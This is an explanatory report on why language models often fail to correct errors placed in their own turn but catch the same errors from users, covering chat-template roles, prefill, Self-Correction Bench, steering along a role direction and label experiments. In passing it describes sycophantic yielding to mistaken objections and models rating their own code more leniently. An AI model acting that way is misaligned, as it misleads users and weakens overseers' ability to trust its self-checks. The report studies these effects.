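# Why role framing changes whether language models accept correction of their own errors

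## How a model is told who said what, and what counts as accepting a correction

Whether a large language model corrects a mistake depends partly on where it appears in the conversation. A model may correct a false statement from a user but leave the same statement uncorrected in its own answer. It may also drop a correct answer because a user objects. Researchers have proposed these explanations: gaps in the training data, the labels that mark each speaker's text, a tendency to stick with earlier choices, and deference to whoever is speaking.

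*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gives a simple example in which a user asks a model for the answer to 1 + 1. In one version, the user's message also contains the words "The answer is 3", and the model replies that this is wrong and that the answer is 2. In the other, Tsui writes "The answer is 3" into the model's own reply and lets the model continue, and it ends its turn without adding anything. The model can answer the question correctly, since it did so when the 3 came from the user. The two versions differ only in who appears to have written the error, and because the model receives only text, something in the text must indicate who that is.

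### Roles and the chat template

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers, stresses that chat models work the same way. Developers train a base model on a huge body of text and then train it further on conversations, but each conversation is still one long sequence, with no separate channel for the speaker's identity. An application stores the chat as a list of messages, each with a role and some content. A chat template (a fixed format that goes with the model) converts the list into a single string, with special tokens that mark where each message starts and whose it is.

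Most systems use four roles. In *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), system messages carry instructions, a persona and limits on behaviour, and user messages carry input from outside. Assistant messages hold the model's earlier output, including its reasoning and the actions it chose. Tool messages hold results from tools such as a calculator. Some templates lack one of these roles. Google's Gemma-3, for example, has no tool role, which Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) had to work around in their experiments for *The Self-Correction Illusion*.

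Suppose a user writes "Hi there!", the model answers "Nice to meet you!", and the user then asks, "Can I ask a question?" In one common format, the model receives this conversation as one string. Each message has an opening marker, the word "user" or "assistant", a line break, the text, and a closing marker. After the last message, the software adds another opening marker and the word "assistant" to cue the model to answer. Hugging Face warns that without this cue, a model may simply continue the user's message.

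The input identifies the model's own turns only by the word "assistant" next to a marker and by their position in the string. Some formats, such as the Mistral-7B-Instruct template, have no opening label for the model's replies. That template puts a pair of tags around each user message, and a reply is whatever comes after the closing tag. Zephyr-7B, which was built on the same base model, labels both speakers.

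In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models treat the assistant role as special by placing the same 150 texts in assistant, user and system messages. They studied 25 open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. In 13 of them, the internal representation of the assistant version was distinct, while those of the user and system versions were similar. When asked who had written a message, seven of these 13 models identified the assistant messages as their own. One of the seven, Qwen3.8-27B, answered "you" with probability 0.77 for assistant messages and at most 0.07 for the others. In six of the seven, the researchers replaced the internal values that distinguished the assistant version with those from a user message, and the models almost stopped claiming the text as their own. The twelve models outside this group of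 13 neither represented the assistant version distinctly nor identified the assistant messages as their own. Any explanation that depends on models treating the assistant role as special must account for the roughly half of these models that show no sign of doing so.

### Prefill, and who really wrote the text

In the 1 + 1 example, Tsui put the 3 into the assistant's turn as if the model had written it. This technique is called prefill. The software leaves off the marker that would close the message, so the model continues from the last word. Developers also use prefill for everyday purposes, such as starting a reply with the first characters of a data format so that the model writes the rest in that format.

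Researchers call text that the model generated "on-policy" and text from elsewhere "off-policy"; this report calls them "own-generated" and "supplied". When a model fails to fix an error it made itself, it may lack the knowledge to do so. Supplied errors make it possible to rule this out. Tsui plants an identical error in the user's message and in the assistant's turn, and a model that corrects the user's version has the knowledge it needs to correct the same error in the assistant's turn.

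But supplied text is an imperfect substitute for a model's own. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how uncertain models are about the next token as they process different texts. They used entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p runs over the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Low entropy means that the model is confident. They gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answers to the same 20 prompts, some its own and some from four other models. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers whether they were placed in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn or outside any template, and the gap between its own and the others' answers was widest in the assistant's turn. All five models had their lowest entropy on their own answers when the text was in the assistant's turn. The gap was near zero for models of about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats (the unit of entropy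 with natural logarithms) at about 70 billion.

A large model in a prefill experiment therefore receives text that is labeled as its own but isn't worded the way it would write. Experiments with supplied errors could easily understate what happens when the model made the error itself.

Experiments that plant an error in an unfinished reply mostly cannot be run on the newest commercial models. Tsui worked mostly with open-weight models because most commercial ones do not allow the necessary control over the assistant's turn, and the restriction has tightened since. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) does not support prefill, and attempting it on Claude Haiku 5.5 (October 2026) can return an error.

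Who wrote a text is a separate question from who the model is led to think wrote it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that check their own actions, distinguishes two ways of indicating authorship to a model. With explicit attribution, the prompt states the author in words, such as "you wrote this". With implicit attribution, the model must infer the author from the structure of the conversation, such as the text's position in an earlier assistant turn. The comparison case is a fresh context, a new conversation in which a user message presents the work without the history of how it was made.

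Khullar and colleagues vary attribution and true origin separately, so a model may see its own code presented as someone else's, or the reverse. In their experiments, telling a model that it had written the code did not by itself make it more lenient, but the code's position in the conversation did.

### Four ways to score a correction

Studies in this area measure four different things that could count as "accepting a correction", and a model can do well on one while doing badly on another.

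Chen and colleagues plant a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and ask a model to audit its work. A second language model then judges whether the reply explicitly identifies that step as wrong. The explicit-correction rate is the share of replies judged to do so, regardless of whether the final answer is right.

Tsui scores the final answer, so a model succeeds if it reaches the correct result despite the planted error, however it gets there. The self-correction blind spot is one minus the ratio of accuracy with the error in the model's own turn to accuracy with the error in the user's message. A model that recovers from 80% of errors in user messages and 20% of the same errors in its own turn has a blind spot of 75%. A model that recovers from 8% and 2% has the same blind spot, because the ratio doesn't measure overall accuracy.

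When Chen and colleagues re-scored their own arithmetic trials, they found that models often repaired an error without naming it. With the false step in its own reasoning, Qwen2.5-72B named the error in 16.7% of trials but reached the right final answer in 76.7%. Llama-3.3-70B never named it and was right in 70%. Both models mostly recalculated without mentioning the error. When the researchers presented the same false step to Llama as a stored memory in a system message, it named the error in 86.7% of trials and its final accuracy fell to 56.7%, though with 30 tasks a drop of that size could be chance. The same transcripts can therefore support the claim that models fail to correct themselves or the claim that they mostly succeed, depending on whether naming or repair is counted. Which measure matters depends on who uses the output. A silent repair is enough for someone who only wants the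 final number, but it leaves the false step in place for an overseer who reads the reasoning or a program that takes the intermediate result as its input.

Khullar and colleagues measure how a model rates its own work before anyone has proposed a correction. They ask it to score correctness or risk from 0 to 10, or to approve or reject a piece of code. The rating may determine whether anyone looks for an error. Because a favorable rating may be deserved, they compare ratings of the same action under different attributions and, where they can, check the ratings against a fact such as whether the code passes its tests.

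The remaining measure is whether a model changes its answer when a user challenges it by offering an argument, supplying a different answer, or just expressing doubt. Most experiments on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user more than the evidence or argument warrants, use this measure. A high rate of acceptance is much harder to interpret here than in the experiments of Tsui and of Chen and colleagues, because a challenge may be mistaken, whereas the errors they planted are real.

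A model that gives way to every objection accepts 100% of valid corrections, but it also accepts 100% of mistaken ones, so its final answer is whatever the last objector believed. A model that never gives way is no better at judging objections, because in both cases the merit of the objection makes no difference to the outcome. A model should accept valid corrections at a higher rate (a) than mistaken ones (b).

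A model can accept valid corrections much more often than mistaken ones and still lose accuracy. If it accepts a fraction a of V valid corrections and a fraction b of M mistaken ones, it gains aV right answers and loses bM, so its accuracy improves only if a/b is larger than M/V. Suppose a model gets 80 questions out of 100 right and a user objects to every answer, so that 20 of the objections are valid. If the model accepts 90% of the valid corrections and 20% of the mistaken ones, it gains 18 right answers and loses 16. If b is 30% instead, it loses 24 and ends up with fewer right answers than if it had ignored the user. The required ratio also rises with the model's accuracy. When the user objects to every answer, a has to be more than four times b at 80% accuracy and more than nineteen times b at 95%. Real users presumably object more often when the model is wrong, which lowers the required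 ratio, but by how much depends on the users.

Planted errors call for a milder version of the same caution, because if every claim in a test is false, a model that rejects every claim gets a perfect explicit-correction rate. Researchers can distinguish good judgement from a habit of objecting only if the test also includes true claims.

### Self-correction research before 2025

Interest in self-correction grew quickly in 2023 with methods such as Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, in which a model writes an answer, comments on it and then uses the comments to rewrite it. These methods were based on the plausible hypothesis that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. People work this way, and early papers reported gains on a range of tasks.

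*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., October 2023) found that models often failed to improve their reasoning when they revised it without outside feedback, and sometimes made it worse.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the conflicting results and traced much of the conflict to how the experiments were set up. Some studies used weak initial prompts, which produced poor first answers that were easy to improve. Others used the correct answers during the correction process, which no real application could do. Apart from those studies, the survey found no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves on general tasks through prompting alone, except where answers were unusually easy to check. Models did correct themselves when they had reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running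 a program, or after large-scale training in self-correction.

The survey found that the bottleneck is the feedback step. Kamoi told *Communications of the ACM*, in the article "Self-Correction in Large Language Models", that a model has to detect an error before it can fix it. The same article reports that Liangming Pan's group tested six models and found that all of them favoured their own output. This bias grew with each round of self-correction, which often improved the wording but not the substance.

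In *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors, but Can Correct Them given the Error Location*, Tyen and colleagues found that models struggled to locate a faulty reasoning step themselves but could usually correct it once someone pointed it out.

That diagnosis fits long chains of reasoning, where an error can be hard to find among many correct steps, but it fits the 1 + 1 example badly. "The answer is 3" contains only one claim, so there is nothing to search through, and the model spots the error at once when the user makes it. Something other than difficulty in finding errors must be involved. The usual remedies of the period were extra training, outside verifiers and critique by other models. Chen and colleagues point out that none of these tested what happens when the same claim moves from one role to another, so they would not have revealed this other cause.

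## The view that training did not teach models to correct themselves

Developers train chat models on example conversations in which the assistant's replies are mostly clean, finished answers. Many of these replies point out a user's mistake, but very few stop halfway to take back something the assistant has just written. A model trained this way may therefore have the knowledge it needs to correct itself and lack only the habit of starting. Tsui makes the most detailed case for this view, extending the 1 + 1 test to about two thousand errors.

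### The benchmark and its main result

Self-Correction Bench has three datasets, which range from trivial errors to realistic ones. SCLI5 (short for "Self-Correct Like I am 5") contains 286 tasks that need no reasoning, each with an obviously wrong answer, such as a number that is off by one. GSM8K-SC contains 1,313 school-level word problems. For each, Tsui had GPT-4.1 write one mistake into a multi-step solution and had Gemini 2.5 Flash confirm that the mistake led to a wrong answer. PRM800K-SC contains 448 mathematical solutions with real errors made by a language model.

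The next tests used 14 open-weight models, none of them a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers). Each model was shown every error in both roles. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the final answers by comparing them with the correct ones. It agreed with both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 95% of a sample of 238 answers, so the choice of judge probably matters little.

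Written as a formula, the blind spot is

blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in the model's turn) / P(correct | error in the user's message),

where each P is a share of samples. Tsui sets the value to zero if the model never recovers from the user's version. One version of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, recovered from 55.6% of the GSM8K-SC errors in user messages and 36.3% of the same errors in its own turn. The ratio is 0.363 / 0.556 = 0.653, so the blind spot is 0.347.

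The average blind spot across the 14 models was 64.5%. It was 62.8% on problems in logical deduction and object tracking, so the effect isn't limited to mathematics. Two commercial models that still accepted prefill had smaller blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. When Tsui raised the limit on PRM800K-SC from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, DeepSeek-V3's recovery rate rose from 77.5% to 93.8% for errors in user messages, but only from 47.5% to 50.9% for errors in its own turn.

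Individual models differ widely from the average. In a run that sampled tokens with some randomness, Llama-4-Scout fixed 97.6% of the trivial SCLI5 errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, fixed 0.7%. On the harder GSM8K-SC, Llama-4-Scout fixed only 24.8%. Any explanation based on training has to allow for models that already correct themselves when the error is obvious enough.

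### From the training data to the missing correction

The causal argument begins with a count of words that tend to open a correction: "Wait", "But", "However", "No", "Hold on", "Alternatively" and "Hmm". Tsui found that models wrote 179.5% more of these words on GSM8K-SC, and 73.6% more on PRM800K-SC, in response to a user's error than after the same error in their own turn.

The next step was to count the same markers in eight public datasets for training chat models. Five of them consist of ordinary instructions and answers, and in each of these at least three quarters of the examples contain no markers. OpenThoughts3 is a collection of 1.2 million examples generated by a reasoning model. Its median example has 170 markers, and 99% of its examples have at least 14.

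Tsui attributes the difference to people's preference for polished text. People write polished example answers and rate polished answers higher, and models trained on those examples and ratings generate synthetic data that is polished too. In reinforcement learning on outcomes, by contrast, the model makes many attempts at a problem, and training rewards those that end in the right answer. An attempt that goes wrong and recovers earns the same reward as one that never went wrong, so this training does not discourage recovery.

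The counts are weaker evidence than they look. They are totals per example, so they could be higher for reasoning traces simply because those run much longer than ordinary answers. "But" and "However" are also common in text that corrects nothing. The developers of the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models have not published their training data, so the counts show what such data tends to look like, but not what the tested models were trained on.

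A more direct test is to add the supposedly missing ingredient. Tsui took 5,306 reasoning traces from a public collection, Mixture-of-Thoughts, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on them for two passes, with a cheap method (LoRA) that trains a small set of added parameters. The blind spot fell by 76.0% on average. A second comparison used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its 70-billion-parameter sibling, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned from Llama models on 600,000 reasoning traces. Their blind spots were 84.1% smaller on average than those of the comparison models. For the three 8-billion-parameter models, the blind spots were:

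| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | After 5,306 traces | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 0.829 | 0.088 | 0.490 |
| GSM8K-SC | 0.971 | 0.347 | 0.134 |
| PRM800K-SC | 0.889 | 0.212 | 0.005 |

Over 98% of the traces came from subjects other than mathematics, because the length limit had excluded most of the mathematical ones, yet the model improved on mathematical problems. This strongly suggests that the traces taught the model a general habit of correction rather than new mathematical knowledge.

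Some of the improvement on SCLI5 probably comes from the denominator of the formula, though, which is the model's accuracy on errors in user messages. In the run with random sampling, the original Llama model fixed about 18% of the SCLI5 errors in its own turn. With a blind spot of 0.829, this implies that it fixed at least 80% or so of them in user messages. After fine-tuning, it fixed 61.9% in its own turn, much more than before, and 67.8% in user messages, which is apparently a decline. That decline also makes the blind spot smaller. If accuracy on user errors had stayed at 90%, say, the blind spot would be 0.31 instead of 0.088.

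Showing that these traces shrink the blind spot also does not prove that their absence caused it. Reasoning traces teach a model several things at once, including to write at length before it settles on an answer. Tsui attributes a large share of the reduction to the error-correcting content, but adds that the remaining solutions still rule out wrong options in multiple-choice questions, which works much like correction. The fine-tuning result shows that the blind spot is easy to reduce, and it is decent but incomplete evidence about the cause.

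### What happens when the model has to continue from "Wait"

If models can correct themselves but fail to start, supplying the first word should be enough. Tsui added "Wait" after the planted error in the model's turn and let the model continue, without further training. The blind spot fell by 89.3% on average, and mean accuracy rose by 156%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

This makes sense for a system that predicts the next token. In chat training data, a complete answer like "The answer is 3" is usually followed by the end of the turn, while in almost any text "Wait" is usually followed by a second thought. Tsui suggests that models learned this second association in pretraining, from general text, before they were trained to chat. So they learned how to continue after "Wait" but rarely learned to write it after their own errors.

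The effect varied by model on the realistic errors of PRM800K-SC. With "Wait", DeepSeek-V3 did about as well on errors in its own turn as on errors in user messages (77.2% against 77.5%). Phi-4 rose from 9.2% to 32.8% on errors in its own turn, against 71.4% for errors in user messages, so more than half of its blind spot remained. "Wait" strongly hints that something is wrong, which is always true in this benchmark because every item in the three datasets contains an error. The 89.3% figure therefore doesn't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

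Results from reasoning models also support this view, because their training is full of corrections. Tsui found that their blind spots were small. Some were negative, meaning that the model did slightly better when the error was in its own turn than when it was in a user message. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, for instance, recovered from 91.6% of GSM8K-SC errors in its own turn and 88.9% of those in user messages. Reasoning models often began their successful corrections with a marker such as "Wait", which Phi-4-reasoning-plus used to open 86% of its successful corrections on SCLI5.

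Non-reasoning models came close to their reasoning counterparts when given the word "Wait". Averaged over the three datasets, DeepSeek-V3 recovered from 56.7% of errors in its own turn without "Wait" and 90.2% with it, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 recovered from 90.8% without it. Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% without "Wait" and 86.8% with it, compared with 84.3% in its reasoning mode.

The Qwen3 result fits poorly with a simple version of the training account. These models have one set of weights and two modes, which the chat template switches between, and their training included a lot of reinforcement learning on reasoning. Qwen3-14B corrects itself most of the time with the reasoning mode on, but the blind spot returns when the mode is off. So training did teach the model to correct itself, but only in one kind of context. Tsui similarly says that the template puts the model into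 one of two distinct distributions of text. A developer who adds corrections to the training data could get a model that corrects itself only in contexts resembling that data.

### The conversational-role direction

So far the evidence concerns what goes into the models and what comes out. Tsui also compared what happens inside two of them, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, when an error changes places. As a model processes a token, it keeps a long list of numbers for that token (the residual stream) which each layer updates. Tsui recorded this list, h, at the last token of each planted error, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's, and averaged the difference over N errors:

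d = (1/N) Σ (h_internal − h_external)

Tsui calls d the conversational-role direction. Both members of each pair contain the same question and the same error, so what the numbers encode about arithmetic should mostly cancel, leaving what consistently changes when the error moves from one role to the other. This is why a direction computed on word problems can carry over to trivial sums. From the middle layers onward, the directions from the three datasets were significantly more similar than expected by chance, based on 1,000 random permutations.

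That similarity only shows that the models represent the change of role consistently. To test whether this representation affects correction, Tsui computed d on GSM8K-SC and subtracted a multiple of it while the model processed an error in its own turn. Tsui intervened only in the 13th layer, at the last token of the error. This left the text unchanged but moved the model's internal state toward the state it would have had if the user had made the error.

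As the multiple rose from 1 to 3, the models corrected more of the errors in their own turn, including on the other two datasets. A random direction of the same size generally had little effect, and pushing the opposite way generally left the correction rate unchanged or lowered it. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on SCLI5, which had little room to improve because its blind spot was only 18%.

A multiple of 5 was too large. Llama's accuracy on SCLI5 dropped from 48.6% to 27.3%, and the model occasionally wrote a new assistant label before its correction, as if replying to a user's message.

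"Wait" clearly improved correction in both models but barely shifted their state along d. Tsui measured a shift equivalent to a steering multiple of 0.09 in Llama and 0.01 in Qwen, compared with the multiples of 1 to 3 used in steering. If "Wait" worked by making the model process its own text as if it were someone else's, the shift should have been larger. There seem to be at least two nearly independent ways to trigger a correction. One depends on the role, and the other probably depends on the old association between "Wait" and second thoughts.

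The role direction complicates the training account, because a model that corrects an error after only a small shift toward the user's role can hardly lack the skill. Tsui replies that training produced the dependence on role, and that fine-tuning on traces full of corrections should affect both routes. Measuring the direction before and after fine-tuning could test this. In Tsui's design, the role label and the position of the error always change together, so Tsui claims an effect of conversational role and makes no claim about authorship. Chen and colleagues try to isolate the label by relabeling the same claim. Two models are also a small sample, given that Li and colleagues found no distinct representation of the assistant role in 12 of the 25 models they studied.

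Research on a different problem has found a similar direction. Developers often test an assistant by having another model play the user, but these simulated users are far more patient and cooperative than real ones. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the models' activations. They had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on each of 720 real conversations, covering 24 types of topic, once from the user's perspective and once from the assistant's. They recorded the activations at the first token of each reflection and subtracted the assistant average from the user average to get a "user role vector".

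Adding this vector made the model write more like a user. At layer 11, it raised the model's score from 1.51 to 3.76 on a 1-to-5 scale of how short, casual and unhurried its messages were, while subtracting it lowered the score to 1.05. When asked to predict when a user would leave a conversation, the steered model predicted an early exit in 66.8% of conversations, up from 48.4%. Jeong and colleagues also compared the vector with directions for 20 traits typical of assistants. Most were modestly opposed to it, especially "accommodating", "rational" and "cooperative".

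The method resembles Tsui's, and the strongest effects came from layers 11 to 13, close to the layer Tsui used. But the two directions come from different models and capture different contrasts. Jeong and colleagues changed the perspective the model was asked to adopt, while Tsui changed the label and position of an existing text.

Moving a model along the user role vector changed its tone, patience and cooperativeness together. If the conversational-role direction has similar side effects, some of the extra corrections may occur because the model has become less agreeable in general, which would raise its score on a benchmark made up entirely of errors.

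### A mathematical model of the blind spot

In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) try to derive the blind spot from the mathematics of text generation. They treat an error as a small disturbance to the model's internal state and follow it from step to step. A matrix J_t describes how a small change in the state at step t − 1 alters the state at step t, and the product of these matrices, F, describes how the disturbance changes over the whole text. The spectral radius of F, written ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. If F is applied repeatedly, a disturbance dies away when ρ is below 1 and can grow when ρ is above 1.

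Their central theorem states that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ ≥ 1. The idea is that an error that doesn't fade shapes the model's predictions until the model gives the wrong continuation at least as much probability as the right one. According to a second theorem, a word like "Wait" should trigger a correction if κ, the relative size of its effect on the state, is greater than (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). A third gives a condition under which reinforcement learning for self-correction converges, and a fourth extends the criterion to models that generate images and video.

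The proofs assume that the change at each step is bounded, that each state equals the previous state plus a smooth update, that the largest eigenvalue is unique, and that each reinforcement-learning update has a limited size. Petrova and Vejsiu report ρ values of 1.31 and 1.22 for two ordinary models, which have blind spots above 60%. They report values of 0.81 and 0.74 for two reasoning models, which have blind spots below 10%.

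The theory doesn't explain the pattern. The proof treats the model's own error as a disturbance to its internal state and the user's error as a fixed token in the input, but in Tsui's experiments both errors are tokens in the input. The proof therefore assumes the asymmetry it is supposed to explain. The second assumption also misdescribes transformers, which add updates to the previous state from layer to layer at a single token. Earlier tokens affect later ones through attention.

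The threshold for "Wait" has more serious problems. It is positive only when ρ is below 1, where there is no blind spot to remove according to the first theorem. Petrova and Vejsiu reproduce the "Wait" effect by setting ρ to 0.95, which gives a threshold of 0.026, well below their κ of 0.243 for "Wait". But they put ordinary models above 1, where they write that the threshold is empty and reinforcement learning has to lower ρ first. Yet "Wait" worked on ordinary models without any additional training. The theorem also contradicts its own proof, which derives the condition that κ must be *smaller* than the threshold. If other researchers reproduced the link between ρ and the blind spot, it would be a useful measurement, but for now the model adds little to the case for any of the explanations.

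### Planted errors and natural ones

All the main results concern errors that someone else wrote. A model might treat its own mistakes quite differently, partly because it made them for a reason. G. and Lindsey also found that large models process their own wording with less uncertainty than someone else's.

Tsui checked this with errors that models had made themselves, in mathematical reasoning and in factual questions. The blind-spot formula is useless here because the test includes only errors that the model left uncorrected. The model's accuracy in its own turn is therefore zero by construction, and the formula returns 1 whenever the model catches any of them in a user's message. The share of these errors that the model catches in a user's message is informative, and it is only 4.3% to 10.8%.

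This is the main objection to relying too heavily on the 64.5% figure. If a model misses about nine in ten of its own errors even when a user presents them, the change of role accounts for only a small part of what goes wrong in practice. The errors in PRM800K-SC also came from a language model, but most of the 14 models recovered from more than half of them when they appeared in a user's message. A model often wouldn't have made another system's mistake itself, whereas its own mistakes are, by selection, on questions that it finds hard.

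Tsui replies that 4.3% to 10.8% is a lower bound on the errors that a model could have caught but didn't. With natural errors, we can't tell whether a model that misses an error in a user's message lacks the knowledge to catch it, or has the knowledge and fails to use it there too.

The reply is fair, but it depends on the model having noticed its error whenever it corrects an answer. A model that answers a question a second time will sometimes get it right by luck, without noticing the error, and a true lower bound would have to subtract those cases. Even then, a lower bound of a few per cent is compatible with either a large hidden ability to catch errors or almost none.

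A training experiment strengthens the objection. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach self-correction in the way the training account implies should work. They inserted artificial errors into chains of reasoning and trained models to recognise and fix them, while masking the errors themselves. Performance did not improve significantly, even on simple synthetic tasks. When a model caught its own error, it often repeated it. Wu and colleagues attributed the failure to the difference between artificial errors and those models actually make, which remained a problem even when the artificial errors covered the real ones well.

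This doesn't contradict Tsui's fine-tuning result, since the two experiments used different training data and tested different kinds of error. Tsui trained on 5,306 traces from a reasoning model that had overcome its own difficulties, then tested on planted errors. Wu and colleagues trained on planted errors and tested on natural ones. Together, the results favour a narrower version of the training account. A few thousand examples can teach a model to start correcting errors it can recognise, but learning to recognise and repair its own errors seems to require practice on them. Wu and colleagues offer this as a reason why reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts has worked where their method failed.

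## The view that the role label decides whether an error is named

When Tsui moved an error from the model's turn to the user's message, both its label and its position changed, so either could explain the blind spot. Chen and colleagues left the error in the model's own reasoning and repeated it word for word elsewhere in the conversation under various labels. The repetition often made models far more likely to point out the error. Chen and colleagues conclude that whether a model rejects a false claim depends mainly on the claim's label, and that much of the failure to self-correct comes from the chat template rather than from a lack of ability.

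### One wrong product, five conditions

The models in these experiments work as agents and write their reasoning in marked "thought" blocks. For each task, the researchers inserted a false intermediate claim as a new thought and let the model continue for two turns. They kept only the tasks in which the model left the claim uncorrected, then ran each one under five conditions.

Suppose the claim is 5 × 16 = 96 (the product is really 80). In the baseline condition, it appears only in the model's thought. A final message asks the model to audit its reasoning, explicitly identify any intermediate result that looks wrong, and correct it before answering. The other four conditions add one message just before this request:

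- a user message that reads "Wait, 5 × 16 = 96"
- a user message that reads "5 × 16 = 96"
- a tool message in which a calculator seems to have returned the claim
- a system message that holds the claim as a stored memory, between tags containing the word "memory"

The software checked a digital fingerprint of the claim in every trial to make sure that it was the same to the last character.

In the baseline condition, the model works out the right final answer again and never mentions the 96. When the 96 comes back as a memory, the model can reply that the memory gives 96 and that this is incorrect. How often models do so depends on the label. These are the rates for two models on 30 arithmetic tasks each:

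| Where the claim appears | Qwen2.5-72B names the error | Qwen2.5-72B answers correctly | Llama-3.3-70B names the error | Llama-3.3-70B answers correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own thought only | 16.7% | 76.7% | 0% | 70.0% |
| Also in a user message, after "Wait" | 40.0% | 80.0% | 56.7% | 73.3% |
| Also in a user message | 43.3% | 86.7% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Also in a tool message | 43.3% | 76.7% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
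| Also in a memory entry | 70.0% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 56.7% |

The full study covers 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 tasks each, or somewhat fewer for commercial models whose providers limited requests. Besides arithmetic, it uses two kinds of logic problem. In one, the model puts five things in order from a set of clues, and the false claim concerns two that aren't next to each other, so refuting it takes several steps of reasoning. The other is similar but multiple-choice.

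In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one label significantly raised the explicit-correction rate, and the best label raised it by 23 to 93 percentage points. The largest gain was Llama's on the ordering puzzles, from 0% to 93% with a plain user message. The two exceptions were gpt-oss-20B on arithmetic and Qwen2.5-72B on the multiple-choice problems, which already named the error in 77% and 67% of baseline trials. After a strict adjustment for 48 comparisons, nine combinations still had a significant gain.

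### Repetition, boundaries and the word "memory"

The extra message repeats the claim, puts it near the end of the conversation, separates it from the surrounding text and gives it a label. Chen and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of each change in further experiments with Qwen2.5-72B on the arithmetic tasks.

To test repetition and recency, the researchers put a second copy of the false claim at the same late point in the conversation, but inside another of the model's own thoughts. The explicit-correction rate was 23.3%, which is 6.7 points above the baseline, a difference that may be due to chance. With the memory entry, the rate was 70.0% in the same run. Repetition and recency therefore explain little of the gain.

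A second experiment added the label in stages. With no wrapper around the claim, the model named the error in 16.7% of trials. Square brackets raised this to 33.3%, the prefix "NOTE:" to 36.7%, and a pair of tags with no meaningful label to 40.0%. Presenting the claim as a memory entry again gave 70.0%. The researchers attribute 17 to 23 points to the boundary around the claim and a further 30 to the role label.

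But the last stage changes two things, because a memory entry is a system message and contains the word "memory". Another test kept the system message and changed only the word. "Retrieved" gave 63.3%, "context" and "reference" 53.3%, and "note" 50.0%. The nonsense word "xqzy" gave 30.0%, no better than the label-free tags. On these tasks, the system role seems to contribute nothing by itself, and the word in the tag accounts for the extra 30 points. A plain user message, at 43.3%, also did about as well as the label-free tags.

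That fits poorly with the claim that the chat-template role makes the difference. The Llama results support the claim better. On arithmetic, a user message raised Llama's rate from 0% to 60.0%, while a tool message with the same claim raised it only to 3.3%. Both were separate messages in the same place, so a message boundary can't explain the gap, although some of it may come from how Llama's template formats tool messages.

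Related studies also find that wording and message boundaries can matter as much as roles. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions and varied only how the instructions arrived. The models followed the first instruction 72% to 95% of the time when two shared a message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when each had its own message. In tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, every model followed an operator's policy at the start of the conversation less often when it was a real system message than when it was labelled text in a user message. The study tested instructions rather than factual claims, but it shows that moving text to a new message changes more than its role.

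In *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Li and Liu (2026) tested factual claims by adding a wrong answer to each of 500 multiple-choice questions and changing only the word in front of it. GPT-5.5 adopted the wrong answer 95.6% of the time after "Instruction:" and 11.4% of the time after "Example:". On arithmetic problems, where the model has to work out the answer, adoption fell to near zero.

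### The addressability account

Chen and colleagues explain their results with a property they call addressability. A model can check whether 5 × 16 is 96, but its training on conversations mostly rewarded it for responding to outside messages and rarely had it respond to its own reasoning. When a user asks it to audit that reasoning, it therefore solves the problem again, as it was trained to do. The extra message turns the claim into an outside statement, which the model can quote and reject.

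This view differs from the explanation that models forget to check their work, in which case telling them to check should help. The researchers left the claim in the model's thought but replaced the audit request with prompts urging the model to distrust itself. The explicit-correction rate was 3.3% when the prompt warned that earlier thoughts might contain errors, 0% when it warned about the intermediate arithmetic, and 23.3% when it told the model to restate its intermediate results and then verify them. In each case, the model tended to recalculate correctly without identifying the false step.

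Established checking methods did little better on the two open-weight models. The researchers tried Self-Refine, Reflexion (the model reflects on an attempt and tries again) and Chain-of-Verification (it writes questions about its own work and answers each one in a fresh context). Qwen2.5-72B named the error in 6.7% of trials with Self-Refine, 46.7% with Reflexion and 10.0% with Chain-of-Verification, compared with 80.0% for the memory entry and 30.0% for the baseline in the same batch. With Llama, none of the three methods exceeded 6.7%. But on GPT-4o, Self-Refine reached 63.2%, not far below the memory entry's 72.2%.

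Both comparisons are slightly unfair to the alternatives. The original audit request includes an instruction to identify wrong results explicitly, and the vaguer warnings that replaced it gave the model less reason to name an error. The checking methods also had to find the error, whereas the memory entry contains only the error. Chen and colleagues accept the second point and say that in practice another system would first have to pick out suspicious steps. The duplicate inside the model's thought is the fairest control because it singles out the same claim, and it still has little effect.

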